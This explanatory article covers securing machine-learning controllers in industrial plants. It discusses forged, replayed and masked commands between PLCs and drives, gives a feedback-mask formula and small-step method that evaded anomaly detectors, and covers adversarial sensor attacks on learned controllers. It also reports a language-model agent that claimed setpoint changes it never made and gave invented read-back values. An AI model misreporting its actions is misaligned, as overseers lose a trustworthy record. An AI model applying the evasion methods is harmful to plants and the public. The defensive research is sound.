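# Securing machine-learning controllers in safety-critical plants: authenticating commands and protecting the link to the control hardware

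## What is a machine-learning controller, and how does it reach the machinery?

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor or drive physical equipment, such as waterworks pumps or steel furnace heaters. A machine-learning controller is a trained model whose outputs set or change how such equipment runs. Those outputs usually go as messages to a programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that reads sensors and drives machinery in a repeating cycle. The PLC then sends its own messages to the equipment, and measurements travel back the same way. The model rarely drives a motor or valve directly. The link is this whole path, in both directions, and anyone who can write to it can influence the machinery without access to the model.

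### The PLC and its cycle

A PLC repeats one routine. It reads its inputs, which may be a temperature, the position of a switch or a number that another computer has written into its memory. It then runs its control logic on them, writes the results to its outputs and starts again. According to *Cyber security of OT networks*, a survey by Vardhan, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), this cycle takes milliseconds. A new value therefore takes effect almost at once. The basic cycle doesn't check where a value came from, so the logic uses whatever number is in memory when it runs. An engineer who wants such a check has to add it, either in the PLC's program or somewhere in front of the PLC.

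Other systems communicate with a PLC by reading or writing its tags, each of which has a name, a data type and a value. Ahmed, Azzalin and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Manufacturing*, describe a furnace at a forge in Karlskoga, Sweden. Its PLCs expose their tags through a server that uses OPC UA, a common protocol for exchanging data between industrial machines and software. One tag might hold a temperature reading and another the voltage for a heating coil.

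Many of the tags that a model might write contain setpoints, which are the target values a controller maintains, such as a motor speed or a temperature. When a model writes a setpoint of 70 °C, conventional control still determines which valves to open and for how long. The model's mistakes reach the equipment more directly if it writes the valve positions itself.

Plants have protections that do not depend on whoever chooses the setpoint. An interlock is a rule in the controller or the hardware that prevents an unsafe action, such as running a machine with its guard open. A safety instrumented system is a separate system that brings the plant to a safe state when a limit is passed. OT Security Notes (2026), a summary of the US government's guide to OT security, gives its purpose as emergency shutdown. The separation is meant to keep a fault in the ordinary controller from disabling the shutdown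 too.

### Where models sit in a plant

Engineers often describe a plant's networks with the Purdue model, which stacks them in levels from the machinery at the bottom to the business offices at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with eight other agencies, lists typical uses of AI at each level.

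| Purdue level | What sits there | Uses of AI listed by CISA |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Supplying data to train models or reveal deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Operator screens and the supervisory systems for one process or line | Spotting early signs of equipment trouble |
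| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems; historians, which archive process data | Predicting maintenance; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise | Business IT | Improving workflows; analysing plant and business data, including for threats |

Most of these uses involve reading data rather than issuing commands. CISA also places predictive models mainly at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5, perhaps working on data exported from the plant. This broadly matches common practice, but in experiments from 2025 and 2026, language models could already write to PLCs. For security, the tags a model can write matter more than the level of the computer it runs on. A server at level 3 that writes a setpoint into a PLC at level 1 is part of the control system, even if the network diagram labels it otherwise.

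### How a model connects to control

In the most cautious arrangement, the model only advises. It reads plant data and makes recommendations, such as replacing a bearing next month, and a person decides whether to follow them. CISA calls these systems passive, as opposed to active systems, which influence control directly. It advises owners to limit active systems that have no human in the loop. A false recommendation from a passive system can still cause damage, but only if an engineer accepts it.

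A model can also give advice on the PLC's program. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) describes a language-model assistant that helps engineers write PLC code, tried out on a small machine that sorts coloured metal discs. The assistant has four levels of access. At the lowest, it only produces text. At the highest, new code can go to the PLC, but only after an engineer explicitly confirms it. This confirmation matters a great deal because a program can contain interlocks, and a bad program can do things that a bad setpoint could not.

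In a second arrangement the model writes setpoints or similar values to a PLC. The Swedish furnace shows the steps. The furnace is about 25 metres long and heats steel rods with induction coils in five zones. Sensors report temperatures and positions to the PLCs, which update the tags on the OPC UA server. Software collects these into a snapshot of the furnace about once a second and hands it to the model, which chooses for a zone whether to raise, lower or keep the power, or to cut it to a very low value. The coils take a voltage, so the software converts the new power $P_{\text{new}}$ into a new voltage:

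$$V_{\text{new}} = V_{\text{old}}\sqrt{\frac{P_{\text{new}}}{P_{\text{old}}}}$$

A 21% increase in power thus becomes a 10% increase in voltage. The new voltage must pass sanity checks before it can be written to its tag, from which the PLC applies it. Operators can switch the automatic control off. Ahmed and colleagues tested the model's control on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the furnace, so their work describes how the model can reach live equipment but does not yet report results from using it there.

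A model can also run inside the PLC, or on an edge device, a computer placed close to the machine. Heavy computation lengthens a PLC's cycle and delays its other tasks. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) addresses this problem for a controller that solves an optimisation problem at each step and has learned nothing from data. The controller runs on a Siemens S7-1500 PLC, does a fixed number of calculation steps per cycle, and applies its answer only when the calculation has converged, which may take several cycles. The test used a plant simulated on a PC. A learned model too large for one cycle would face the same problem. Running the model in the PLC removes the network messages between the two, but the messages to the machinery and the route for loading a new version of the model remain.

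The newest arrangement is the language-model agent, which takes a goal in ordinary language and pursues it by calling software functions, known as tools. In *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025), a user tells a machine to coat a bundle of wires, and a language model picks a function that writes to the machine's PLC over OPC UA. Each process parameter has a stored minimum and maximum. To start an action, the function writes a short text such as "Apply Coat", which the PLC recognises as the name of a defined sequence. The model can therefore only choose among robot movements that engineers have prepared and adjust speed or length.

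### What deployed models could write

Controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, rarely reach production in safety-critical processes, according to *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026). The paper attributes this to the lack of a principled way to decide whether such a controller is safe to deploy.

One exception is in the gas industry, where the Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated reinforcement-learning agents now directly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia, without an operator choosing each move. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, then connected them to the plant's existing control system to use its safety functions. It reports that the plant uses 10% to 15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the unwanted gases, and about 5% less electricity.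 These are initial figures, published while a detailed evaluation was still under way. The announcement does not include the values that the agents can write or the limits on them, which a security engineer would want to know first.

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) gives those details for a smaller case, the heating network of a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Every 180 seconds the model set four devices: two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a heat store. Each heat producer could be off or run at one of two preset temperatures, and the store could charge, discharge or idle, which makes at most 81 combinations. A rule also stopped the model from switching off a heat and power unit that had run for less than three hours.

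The model sent its choices through an interface on the PLC, where they replaced those of the rule-based controller. The PLC still handled lower-level work, such as sequencing pumps and valves and regulating temperatures. If the temperature in the middle of a buffer tank left its permitted band (45 to 85 °C in production mode), the system switched back to the rule-based controller, and the model resumed once the temperature was back in the band. The rule-based controller was the fallback controller, meaning the conventional controller or manual mode that takes over when a model is disconnected.

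The protection kept the plant stable. The model had beaten the rules on four of five measures in a 90-day simulation, but it did worse on four of five in three days on the real equipment. Heat cost 8.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 8.3 under the rules, and the supply temperature missed its target by 3.5 degrees, compared with 1.1. Only carbon dioxide emissions were slightly lower. The runs were short and began from different conditions, so the exact differences deserve little weight. The fallback's design is more instructive for security because a temperature triggered it. As Lademann and colleagues describe it, a harmful command that kept the tank inside its temperature band would not have triggered the fallback, regardless of who sent the command.

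*Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) describes stricter checks on a language-model agent's commands. The plant dries and conditions air for a test chamber, runs on a PLC, and serves several research groups daily. In each run the agent could change only one setpoint, either humidity (between 3% and 7%) or supply-air temperature (between 15 and 21 °C). Before any command reached the plant, ordinary software checked, in order, whether the run allowed that setpoint, whether the value was in range, whether a person had recently written to the plant, and whether the change respected limits on step size, total change and the waiting time between changes. The software then wrote the value, read it back and logged the command.

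Over 14 runs this layer received 61 commands and refused 25. Of those refused, 15 were for a setpoint that the run did not allow, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step. The refusal rate was high partly because nobody had told the agents which setpoint they could use, so they had to find out from the refusals. They reached the target in 12 runs. Their reports were more worrying than the refusals, because in at least four runs they described setpoint changes that had never happened. One agent issued no commands for more than three hours while reporting five changes, and it gave read-back values for four of them. The safety layer's log was the reliable record of what the model had done.

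### An illustrative motor

In this invented example, a model on a plant server sends a motor-speed setpoint, in revolutions per minute (RPM), to a PLC every 10 seconds. Every 2 milliseconds, the PLC passes the current setpoint to a motor drive, the power electronics that feed the motor and regulate its speed, and the drive sends back the measured speed. The permitted range is 1,200 to 1,650 RPM. No command may change the setpoint by more than 50 RPM, and an interlock lets the motor run only when its guard is closed.

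The PLC sends the drive 5,000 messages for every one it receives from the model. Going from the bottom of the range to the top takes at least nine commands from the model. At least 80 seconds pass between the first and the last, which gives an operator some time to notice.

The lower half follows a real test bench from *Covert System Identification Under Timing Constraints* (Mattos, Sobreira and colleagues, 2026), in which a Siemens PLC is connected to a Siemens drive over PROFINET, an industrial form of Ethernet that lacks built-in authentication and encryption. Every 2 milliseconds, the PLC sends two 16-bit numbers, a control word and the speed setpoint, and the drive returns a status word and the actual speed. The setpoint is scaled so that 16,384 represents the reference speed of 1,800 RPM. A setpoint of 1,500 RPM is therefore sent as 13,653, and a step of 50 RPM changes that number by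 about 455. The drive also handles acceleration, so the PLC only has to send the target speed.

### What it means to protect a message

Five properties describe whether the motor's messages are secure. The first is confidentiality, which means that outsiders cannot read the messages, so someone listening on the network learns nothing about the speeds or about the product they might reveal. The second is integrity, which means that nobody has altered a message in transit, so if the server sent 1,500, the PLC receives 1,500. The third is authenticity, which means that a message came from its stated sender. A well-formed command for 1,500 RPM is not authentic if it claims to come from the server but was sent from a visitor's laptop.

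Freshness means that the message is new. Suppose the model sends 1,600 RPM on Monday, and somebody records the message and sends it again on Thursday, when the motor should be running at 1,560 RPM. This is called a replay. The message is unaltered, it came from the model's server, and the 40 RPM step is within the limit, but the command is wrong for Thursday.

Availability means that messages arrive in time to be useful. If one command from the model goes missing, the motor can usually stay at its last setpoint for another 10 seconds. The link between PLC and drive tolerates much shorter gaps. On the test bench of Mattos and colleagues, three missed cycles in a row, or 6 milliseconds, counted as a connection fault. Plants usually put availability ahead of secrecy, which tends to be the main concern in offices. As Vardhan and colleagues point out, a control loop that pauses for a security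 update can spoil the product or leave the plant in an unsafe state.

None of the five properties makes a command safe. CISA distinguishes safety, the prevention of physical harm, from security, the protection of information and information systems. A command from the model to run the motor at 1,650 RPM while a bearing is overheating can be authentic, intact, fresh and on time, and still wreck the motor.

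Cryptography provides some of these properties, and its tools differ in who can create a proof and who can check it. A message authentication code (MAC) is a short code that the server computes from the message and a secret key it shares with the PLC. The PLC repeats the calculation, and if the codes match, the message is unaltered and came from a holder of the key. Because both ends hold the same key, a MAC cannot prove which of them produced a disputed message.

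A digital signature can show that a command came from the model's server. The server makes the signature with a private key that no other machine holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check it, including an investigator months later. Signatures generally take more computation than message authentication codes (MACs), which matters on a small controller. Whoever checks a signature also needs to know whose public key they are using. A certificate is a statement, signed by an authority that the plant trusts, that a given key belongs to the model's server until a given date.

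Encryption keeps a message confidential by scrambling it so that only someone with the right key can read it. On its own, it provides little other protection. With some encryption methods, an attacker can change an encrypted setpoint without being able to read it, so well-designed channels combine encryption with a MAC or something equivalent.

A MAC or signature alone doesn't prove that a message is fresh, because an old one remains valid. The protected message must also contain something that changes, such as a counter, the time or a nonce (a number that the sender uses only once). In tests in *CITADEL* (2026), a study of jamming detection in industrial wireless networks, replayed measurements evaded part of the detection system 93.7% of the time, while random digital changes did so at most 13.5% of the time. The study proposes attaching a nonce to each batch of measurements. It also proposes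 mutual TLS, a protocol in which both ends prove their identity before they exchange data over an encrypted connection, and a regular "heartbeat" message, sent every five seconds by default, whose absence reveals a broken link.

The heartbeat detects when the model's server stops responding but cannot bring it back. The PLC still has to send the drive a command 2 milliseconds later, so someone must decide in advance whether it should repeat the last setpoint, send a value from a fallback controller or order the drive to stop.

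## What can an attacker do to commands on their way to the machinery?

### Why a PLC accepts any well-formed write

In Modbus, a common industrial protocol, a command to write a value to a PLC consists of little more than a device number, a code that means "write", the number of a memory location and the new value. The PLC checks that the code and the location exist and that the value has the right length, then stores the value. Nothing in the message proves who sent it. Mattos, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants*, note that Modbus has no encryption or authentication, so an attacker can easily pose as a legitimate sender. PROFINET, which connects the PLC and the drive in the motor example, has the same weakness.

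Networks attach a checksum to each message, a number calculated from its contents, so that the receiver can discard messages garbled by electrical noise. The calculation uses no secret, so an attacker who changes a setpoint can also calculate the new checksum. Owners can restrict a PLC to a list of approved network addresses, which keeps out casual intruders. But an attacker can send messages under a false address, and one who has taken over the model's server already has an approved address. To distinguish the server's commands from forgeries, the PLC needs evidence that depends on a secret key, such as a message authentication code (MAC).

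The attacker still has to reach the PLC, but this is easy at some plants. Mattos and colleagues searched public listings of internet-connected devices and found at least one US water facility with Modbus open to the internet, and 47 cases of an exposed remote-desktop service.

### Five ways to interfere with the motor

Suppose the PLC in the motor example itself refuses any setpoint outside 1,200 to 1,650 RPM and any step of more than 50 RPM. An attacker might forge, alter, replay, delay or drop commands on either half of the link. Mattos and colleagues tested altered commands on real equipment in 2026. The effects described below for the other four attacks come from reasoning about the example, not from experiments.

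Forgery is simplest between the server and the PLC. An attacker on the plant network can write 1,550 RPM to the setpoint tag in place of the model's 1,500. The value passes both limits, so the motor speeds up in about a tenth of a second and stays at the forged speed until the model's next command arrives, up to 10 seconds later. The attacker can then write again. Rapid forgery also defeats the purpose of the step limit. The model needs at least 80 seconds to cross the permitted range, but an attacker can send the same nine commands within a second. An operator has time to react only if the PLC also enforces a wait between changes, as the software in Joo and Kim's air-conditioning experiment did.

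A single forged message between the PLC and the drive has little effect, because a genuine one follows within 2 milliseconds, and the test-bench drive can change speed by less than 1 RPM in that time. An attacker who wants a lasting effect does better to intercept and change the genuine messages, which is a man-in-the-middle attack.

The bench represents 1,500 RPM as the number 13,653. The attacker replaces it with 15,474, and the drive takes the motor to 1,700 RPM. That is above the permitted maximum, but the PLC applied its limits before sending the message, and the drive has no such limits unless an engineer has set them there too. If the motor turns a centrifugal pump, its power draw rises with roughly the cube of the speed, so running 13% faster takes about 46% more power, and the motor may overheat.

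Interlocks are also at risk from an attacker in this position. If the PLC's program stops the motor when someone opens the guard, the stop order travels to the drive in the control word, next to the setpoint. Mattos and colleagues note that an attacker could rewrite the part of this word that enables the drive, although they did not change it in their experiments. An interlock wired directly into the drive's power circuit does not depend on the message.

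Replaying a command takes less knowledge than forging one. An attacker who noticed that the motor sped up after Monday's order for 1,600 RPM can send the same message again on Thursday without understanding its format. Encryption alone doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can resend the encrypted message unchanged. Replaying an order that starts or stops a machine is more dangerous than replaying a setpoint. A recorded "start" order, sent while a technician is clearing a blockage, would start the motor unless the guard was open and the interlock worked.

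Delay can make a sound controller unstable. Suppose the model tries to reduce the pressure in a pipe slightly by lowering the speed setpoint from 1,600 to 1,550 RPM, but an attacker delays every command by 30 seconds. The pressure doesn't change at first, so the model orders 1,500 and then 1,450. When the three reductions take effect, the pressure falls much too far, and the model starts to raise the speed, again with a 30-second lag. The speed may swing up and down for as long as the delay lasts, even though every command is genuine and arrives in the right order.

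Dropping commands selectively can do more harm than blocking them all. If nothing gets through, the motor stays at its last setpoint and someone eventually notices, but if the attacker drops only the reductions, the speed can only rise. The step limit may also help the attacker. For example, suppose the motor is running at 1,600 RPM and the attacker drops the model's commands for 1,550 and then 1,500. When a command for 1,450 arrives, the PLC compares it with 1,600 and rejects the 150 RPM step. The PLC keeps rejecting the model's commands until the model's software reads the actual setpoint from the PLC and calculates its steps from there.

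Losses between the PLC and the drive are detected much sooner, since 6 milliseconds without traffic cause a connection fault on the bench. The drive's settings determine how it responds to the fault. If they make the motor stop, an attacker can halt production just by interrupting the traffic.

The five methods differ in the access they need, and an attacker who also wants to hide the result needs the most.

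| Interference | Access the attacker needs | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Forge | A way to send messages to the PLC | Which tag holds the setpoint, and its scale |
| Alter | A position on the path | The message format and the scale |
| Replay | A recording of an old message and a way to send it | Roughly what the message did |
| Delay or drop | A position on the path; for crude losses, a way to flood or jam the network | Nothing, if all messages are affected; the format, to pick out particular commands |
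| Alter and hide the effect | A position on the path in both directions | The format, and how the machine responds to a change |

### Hiding a speed change from the operator

An operator whose screen shows 1,700 RPM instead of 1,500 will probably intervene, so an attacker may also falsify the returning speed reading. Mattos and colleagues studied this on a bench setup in which a Siemens S7-1200 PLC controls a 0.55-kilowatt motor through a Siemens drive. They placed a computer with two network ports between the PLC and the switch that leads to the drive. The computer relayed messages in both directions and could rewrite both the setpoint sent to the drive and the measured speed sent back. It had no network address, so other devices could not contact it. Installing it required physical access to the cable, but no password, engineering software or knowledge of the drive's settings.

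The falsified reading comes from a formula that the researchers call a feedback mask:

$$\text{shown speed} = \text{expected speed} + \text{true speed} - \text{predicted speed}$$

The expected speed is what the PLC would receive if nobody had interfered. The true speed is what the drive reports, and the predicted speed is the attacker's estimate of how the motor responds to the hidden command. When the estimate is right, the true and predicted speeds cancel and the PLC receives the expected value. Real readings fluctuate by about half an RPM, and the mask preserves that noise. Sending a constant 1,500 would be simpler but might look suspicious.

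Everything depends on the prediction. The drive accelerates the motor at a nearly constant rate, so the time a change takes is almost proportional to its size. From 35 accelerations of between 100 and 800 RPM, Mattos and colleagues fitted this law, in which $\tau$ is the time in seconds and $\Delta v$ the change in RPM:

$$\tau = 0.00257\,|\Delta v| - 0.020$$

A 200 RPM step therefore takes about 0.49 seconds. The slope gives an acceleration of about 389 RPM per second, and decelerations gave nearly the same figures. The attacker predicts that the speed will change at this constant rate until it reaches the target, then stay there.

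The real motor overshoots slightly before it settles, and the prediction leaves that out. In a hidden step from 1,500 to 1,700 RPM, the prediction is about 1,597 RPM after a quarter of a second, and if the motor is also at 1,597, the PLC receives 1,500. If the motor then overshoots to 1,704 while the prediction stays at 1,700, the PLC receives 1,504. A defender can look for this small, brief bump, which grows with the size of the step.

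### What the detectors caught and missed

The researchers looked for the bump with two detectors that learn normal behaviour from a recording of the motor's speed. One of them, PASAD (Process-Aware Stealthy-Attack Detection), uses a sliding window of 500 readings to reduce normal behaviour to a few typical patterns. It scores each new window by its distance from those patterns and raises an alarm when the score exceeds the highest score from the recording.

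CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is an older and simpler method. It adds up how far the readings stray from their normal mean, after subtracting a small allowance each time. For upward deviations, the running total $g$ changes with each new reading $x$ as follows:

$$g \leftarrow \max(0,\; g + x - \mu - \kappa)$$

Here $\mu$ is the normal mean and $\kappa$ is the allowance, which was 0.28 RPM on the bench. A second total tracks downward deviations in the same way. The alarm threshold was 317.1. If readings stayed 2 RPM too high, each would add 1.72 to the total and trigger an alarm after about 185 readings, so CUSUM can detect a small error if it persists.

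Mattos and colleagues first raised the motor from 1,500 to 1,800 RPM in one masked step, and the attack was detected in all ten trials. The average peak score was 4.2 times the threshold for PASAD and 2.5 times for CUSUM. They then split the same change into smaller steps and let the motor settle after each. With steps of 25 RPM or less, neither detector raised an alarm in any trial, so an attacker could reach 1,800 RPM in 12 steps while the operator's screen still showed about 1,500. With 50 RPM steps, CUSUM detected the attack in three of six trials and PASAD in none. With 100 RPM steps, the highest scores exceeded both thresholds.

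These thresholds were high because the recording used to set them included the motor's start-up, when it overshot to about 1,507 RPM. The detectors had to tolerate that overshoot or raise a false alarm at every restart. Without the start-up, the researchers calculate, PASAD's threshold would fall from 339.7 to about 2.2 and CUSUM's from 317.1 to about 5. Even the smallest hidden steps they tried, 5 RPM each, had a highest PASAD score of 11, which would then have raised an alarm. However, the detectors would either be blind for a period after each restart or need some extra way to recognise one. A motor under a machine-learning controller is harder to monitor because its setpoint may change every 10 seconds, and each legitimate change causes its own overshoot. A detector there would have to take the model's commands into account to predict these overshoots.

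An attacker can't learn how a motor accelerates while it runs at constant speed, so the attacker has to disturb it, with no mask yet to hide the disturbance. A first probe of only 7.5 RPM gave a PASAD score 88 times the threshold. Once the attacker could use a rough law to mask further probes, those of up to 30 RPM escaped both detectors in all five runs, while those of 60 RPM or more raised an alarm every time. If the motor is held at one speed, the attacker therefore has to get the first version of the law from somewhere else.

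Mattos and colleagues note that routine setpoint changes let an attacker learn the plant's response just by listening, and a machine-learning controller may supply those changes. If the model in the motor example changes the setpoint every 10 seconds over an unencrypted link, an attacker who listens for an hour records 360 changes, about ten times the number of accelerations used to fit the law. Most would be smaller than the changes made on the bench, so the resulting law might be less accurate.

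The researchers also tried a more elaborate prediction using N4SID, a standard method that fits a linear model with internal memory to recorded data. Such a model can in principle represent some kinds of overshoot, but it never hid larger steps than the simple ramp did, and the versions trained on larger movements triggered alarms even at 5 RPM. A linear model can't represent the drive's fixed limit on acceleration. Computing time made no difference, since the slowest version took 141 nanoseconds of a 2-millisecond cycle. A nonlinear model that reproduced both the ramp and the overshoot might escape detection altogether, but nobody has tested one on this bench.

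The experiment favours the attacker in some ways. The speed changes took place on the real motor, but the researchers applied the mask afterwards to recorded readings, so they did not measure the delays and lost messages that live rewriting might cause. They derived their ramp law from steps far larger than an attacker could make unnoticed. The PLC only passed the measured speed to the operator and did not use it in any control or safety logic. The detectors had only the falsified reading to work with. A separate speed sensor or power meter, connected by another route, would have shown the change at once.

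### The same idea in a water-treatment plant

The 2025 study by Mattos and colleagues applies the same kind of mask to a much slower process, fluoride dosing at a drinking-water plant in Malaysia, where a change in dosing takes 27 minutes to begin to affect the fluoride level at the outlet. The study is a simulation using a model that other researchers had fitted to the plant's data. The attacker adds an amount to the controller's dosing command, predicts how much the fluoride level will rise as a result, and subtracts that rise from the measurement before it reaches the controller, so the plant appears normal and the controller goes on regulating it.

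How much of the change remains visible depends on how good the prediction is. If the attacker's model predicts $\alpha$ times the true effect, then in the absence of noise

$$\text{visible trace} = (1-\alpha)\times\text{true effect}$$

If the attacker's prediction is 5% off, 5% of the change remains in the measurements. Ordinary sensor noise can hide a change that small, and a slower change leaves less to detect at any moment.

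Mattos and colleagues ran 10,201 simulations, pairing each of 101 attack sizes, from a 100% decrease in the fluoride target to a 100% increase, with each of 101 prediction errors of up to 10% either way. They set both alarm thresholds just above the highest score in attack-free runs. PASAD was steadier, with scores that rose smoothly as the attack or the prediction error grew. CUSUM caught some attacks with small prediction errors that PASAD missed, but its results were inconsistent, and it needed recalibrating whenever the noise level changed. On the motor bench CUSUM did slightly better, at steps of 50 RPM. Neither detector is better everywhere, so a plant would need to try both on its own equipment.

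This attack needs at least as much access as the one on the motor, because the attacker has to read and change both the dosing commands and the measurements. The study assumes the attacker already has a good model of the plant and knows its time delay. It also treats the error in that model as a single scaling factor, whereas a real model could be wrong in more complicated ways. A technician who tested a water sample by hand would still find the true fluoride level, because the attack changes only what travels over the network.

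### Real attacks on control hardware

Attacks so far have been cruder. Mattos and colleagues describe a 2025 incident in Norway in which intruders changed target values in a dam's control system and gave themselves away by trying to enter 999%. In 2023, an Iranian-linked group disabled a PLC that regulated water pressure in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and staff had to take over by hand. The Mattos study covers 30 attacks on water and wastewater facilities over 11 years. None contaminated the water supply, largely because operators could switch to manual control.

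Two campaigns in 2026 show that PLCs are under growing attack. Iranian-linked attacks on Rockwell Automation PLCs in the United States caused disruption and financial losses, according to TechRadar's *US agencies warn Iranian hackers are targeting American critical infrastructure*. In July the FBI, CISA, NSA and partner agencies updated their advisory *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) to add Schneider Electric and Siemens PLCs as targets. They also added guidance on detecting malicious changes to PLC programs, which bypass the link.

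In August, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy (DOE) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a separate warning about Siemens equipment, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). It describes attackers who look for PLCs that are reachable from the internet or poorly protected, some with default passwords, and then use AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, to read and write the PLCs' memory. The agencies say that AI greatly reduces the skill and time this takes. The targets include some safety controllers and the S7-1200 series, which includes the PLC on the motor bench.

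The agencies judge that the attackers are probably studying their targets and preparing to disrupt them later. Greig (2026) reported in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* that the attackers remain unidentified. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, in *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, likewise describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks.

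The advisory covers PLCs in general and does not mention machine-learning controllers, but its findings are relevant to them. A script that can write to a PLC's memory can overwrite a setpoint after the model has sent it, without tampering with the network between the model and the PLC. Some of the advice would need adapting. The agencies recommend alerts for writes outside maintenance periods and for traffic that looks like a script rather than a person. A machine-learning controller writes by script around the clock, so these alerts would sound constantly unless staff switched them off. The plant would have to list which tags the model's server may write and how often, and investigate any other write.

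Laboratory tests suggest that AI can carry out attacks as well as write scripts. In October 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen tested AI agents in an isolated OT laboratory, as Townsend (2026) reported in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*. The agents met every objective in eight scenarios. They navigated unfamiliar industrial systems, changed approach when blocked, and moved physical equipment. Starting from a breach at the network's edge, they reached a control network in just over 16 minutes. Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the subject, since its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises security services to plant owners. How well the result applies to a working plant depends on how closely the laboratory's defences matched real ones.

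If agents like these become common, forgery and replay will get easier first, because they require only access to the right network. The masked attack on the motor still required access to the cable, although an attacker who controlled a switch or gateway on the path might not need it.

No real attack on the link between a machine-learning controller and its machinery appears to have been reported publicly, but this is weak evidence of safety. Few such controllers run in critical processes so far, and an investigator might record an attack on one as an ordinary PLC incident. An attacker who masked the measurements well might also go undetected. Mattos and colleagues similarly caution that the lack of reports of attackers studying a water plant's responses may only mean that current monitoring can't detect this activity.

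## How can false measurements make a sound model give harmful commands?

Suppose the model in the motor example runs a pump and adjusts its speed to keep the pressure in a pipe at 5 bar. An attacker alters the pressure readings on their way to the model so that each is 0.5 bar too low. When the true pressure is 5 bar, the model receives a reading of 4.5 and speeds up the pump until the reading is 5 and the true pressure is 5.5. The attacker hasn't changed the model, and every command is new, unaltered, from the right server, and within the limits on range and step size. Authenticating the sensor's messages would stop this alteration, but not one made at the sensor itself.

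A conventional controller would also act on false readings, but a learned controller has two further weaknesses. It may respond erratically to unusual combinations of readings, which an attacker can search for, and if it keeps learning from plant data, false readings can change the model itself. In *On Deep Reinforcement Learning Security for Industrial Internet of Things*, a study co-authored at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Liu, Yu and colleagues (2021) simulated attacks on an industrial controller during and after its training. The simulated attacker observed the trained controller, inferred its reward function, and used that to plan the attack. The attacks became more successful as the control model became more accurate.

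### Crude and computed changes

The crudest attacks freeze a sensor reading, set it to zero or add a large error. The attacker needs to know little more than what the sensor measures, but simple checks, such as comparing the reading with that of a neighbouring sensor, often expose the change. An attacker who knows the model can do more damage with smaller errors.

If a controller multiplies each of 100 readings by either 0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results, random errors of 0.1 in every reading mostly cancel, and typically move the output by about 0.1. An attacker who knows the signs of the multipliers can shift each reading by 0.1 in the direction that raises the output, which moves it by 1. A neural network is more complicated, but it responds to small changes in roughly this way, and an attacker with a copy of it can calculate the worst direction for each reading.

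In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) fed false voltage readings to a learned controller for a simulated electricity network with 123 connection points. Once an hour, the controller sets inverters, batteries and other devices to keep voltages within bounds. The attacker had a full copy of the controller and could change each reading by up to 10% of the nominal voltage. Changing the readings in a single step, in a direction calculated to cause harm, raised the number of voltage violations from 650 to 3,000. Twenty smaller steps, with the direction recalculated after each, raised it to 5,437. That is 4.53 violations per hour, compared with 0.54 without the attack.

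The controller's overall score, which also counts power losses and the cost of operating the devices, fell further under the single-step attack, so which attack is worse depends on the measure. Utilities commonly keep voltage within about 5% of nominal, so an error of 0.1, or 10%, can make a healthy voltage look like a fault.

In another experiment, the attacker was itself a learned model. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) simulated two wind turbines, one behind the other. Turning the front turbine slightly away from the wind reduces its power somewhat but steers its wake (the slower air behind it) away from the rear turbine. Every 10 seconds, the controller receives the wind speed, wind direction, power and yaw (the turbine's angle to the wind) at each turbine, and adjusts the yaw.

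The attacking model's reward rose as the controller's fell. It received the true readings and could add errors of up to 4 metres per second in wind speed, 10 degrees in wind direction, 20 degrees in yaw and 0.5 megawatts in power. Each error could change by at most a tenth of its limit per step. In the worst case, a controller trained with random errors inside the same limits produced 39% less power than turbines that faced the wind. In one run, the attacker changed the rear turbine's power reading to zero, and the controller commanded yaw angles that would probably have broken a real machine.

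These limits were generous too. The wind blew at only 6 to 7 metres per second, so the wind-speed error could exceed half the true value, and a power error of 0.5 megawatts was enough to hide the rear turbine's entire output. Comparing the two turbines' readings might have caught some of these errors.

Quick and colleagues then trained controllers against a succession of attackers. In the worst case tested, the best controller still produced 7.9% more than unsteered turbines. However, results varied widely between training runs, and some controllers trained this way lost the ability to work with clean readings. In the same study, a conventional optimiser's output fell at worst to about that of unsteered turbines. This was partly because the test assumed that false readings affected only the optimiser's calculations, while the turbines still turned relative to the true wind direction. Still,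 the result suggests that a reference the attacker cannot reach limits the damage.

How visible the false measurements are depends on the attacker's goal. Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024), in *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attacked controllers that charge and discharge a building's battery, in a simulation driven by real Californian data. Forcing the worst action at each step more than tripled electricity consumption but required obvious distortion of the readings. Forcing any wrong action took smaller changes and altered nearly every decision, but it had little effect because many of the wrong actions were close to the right ones. Forcing the controller to switch from charging to discharging, or the reverse, had more than twice the effect of forcing any wrong action, with similar distortion.

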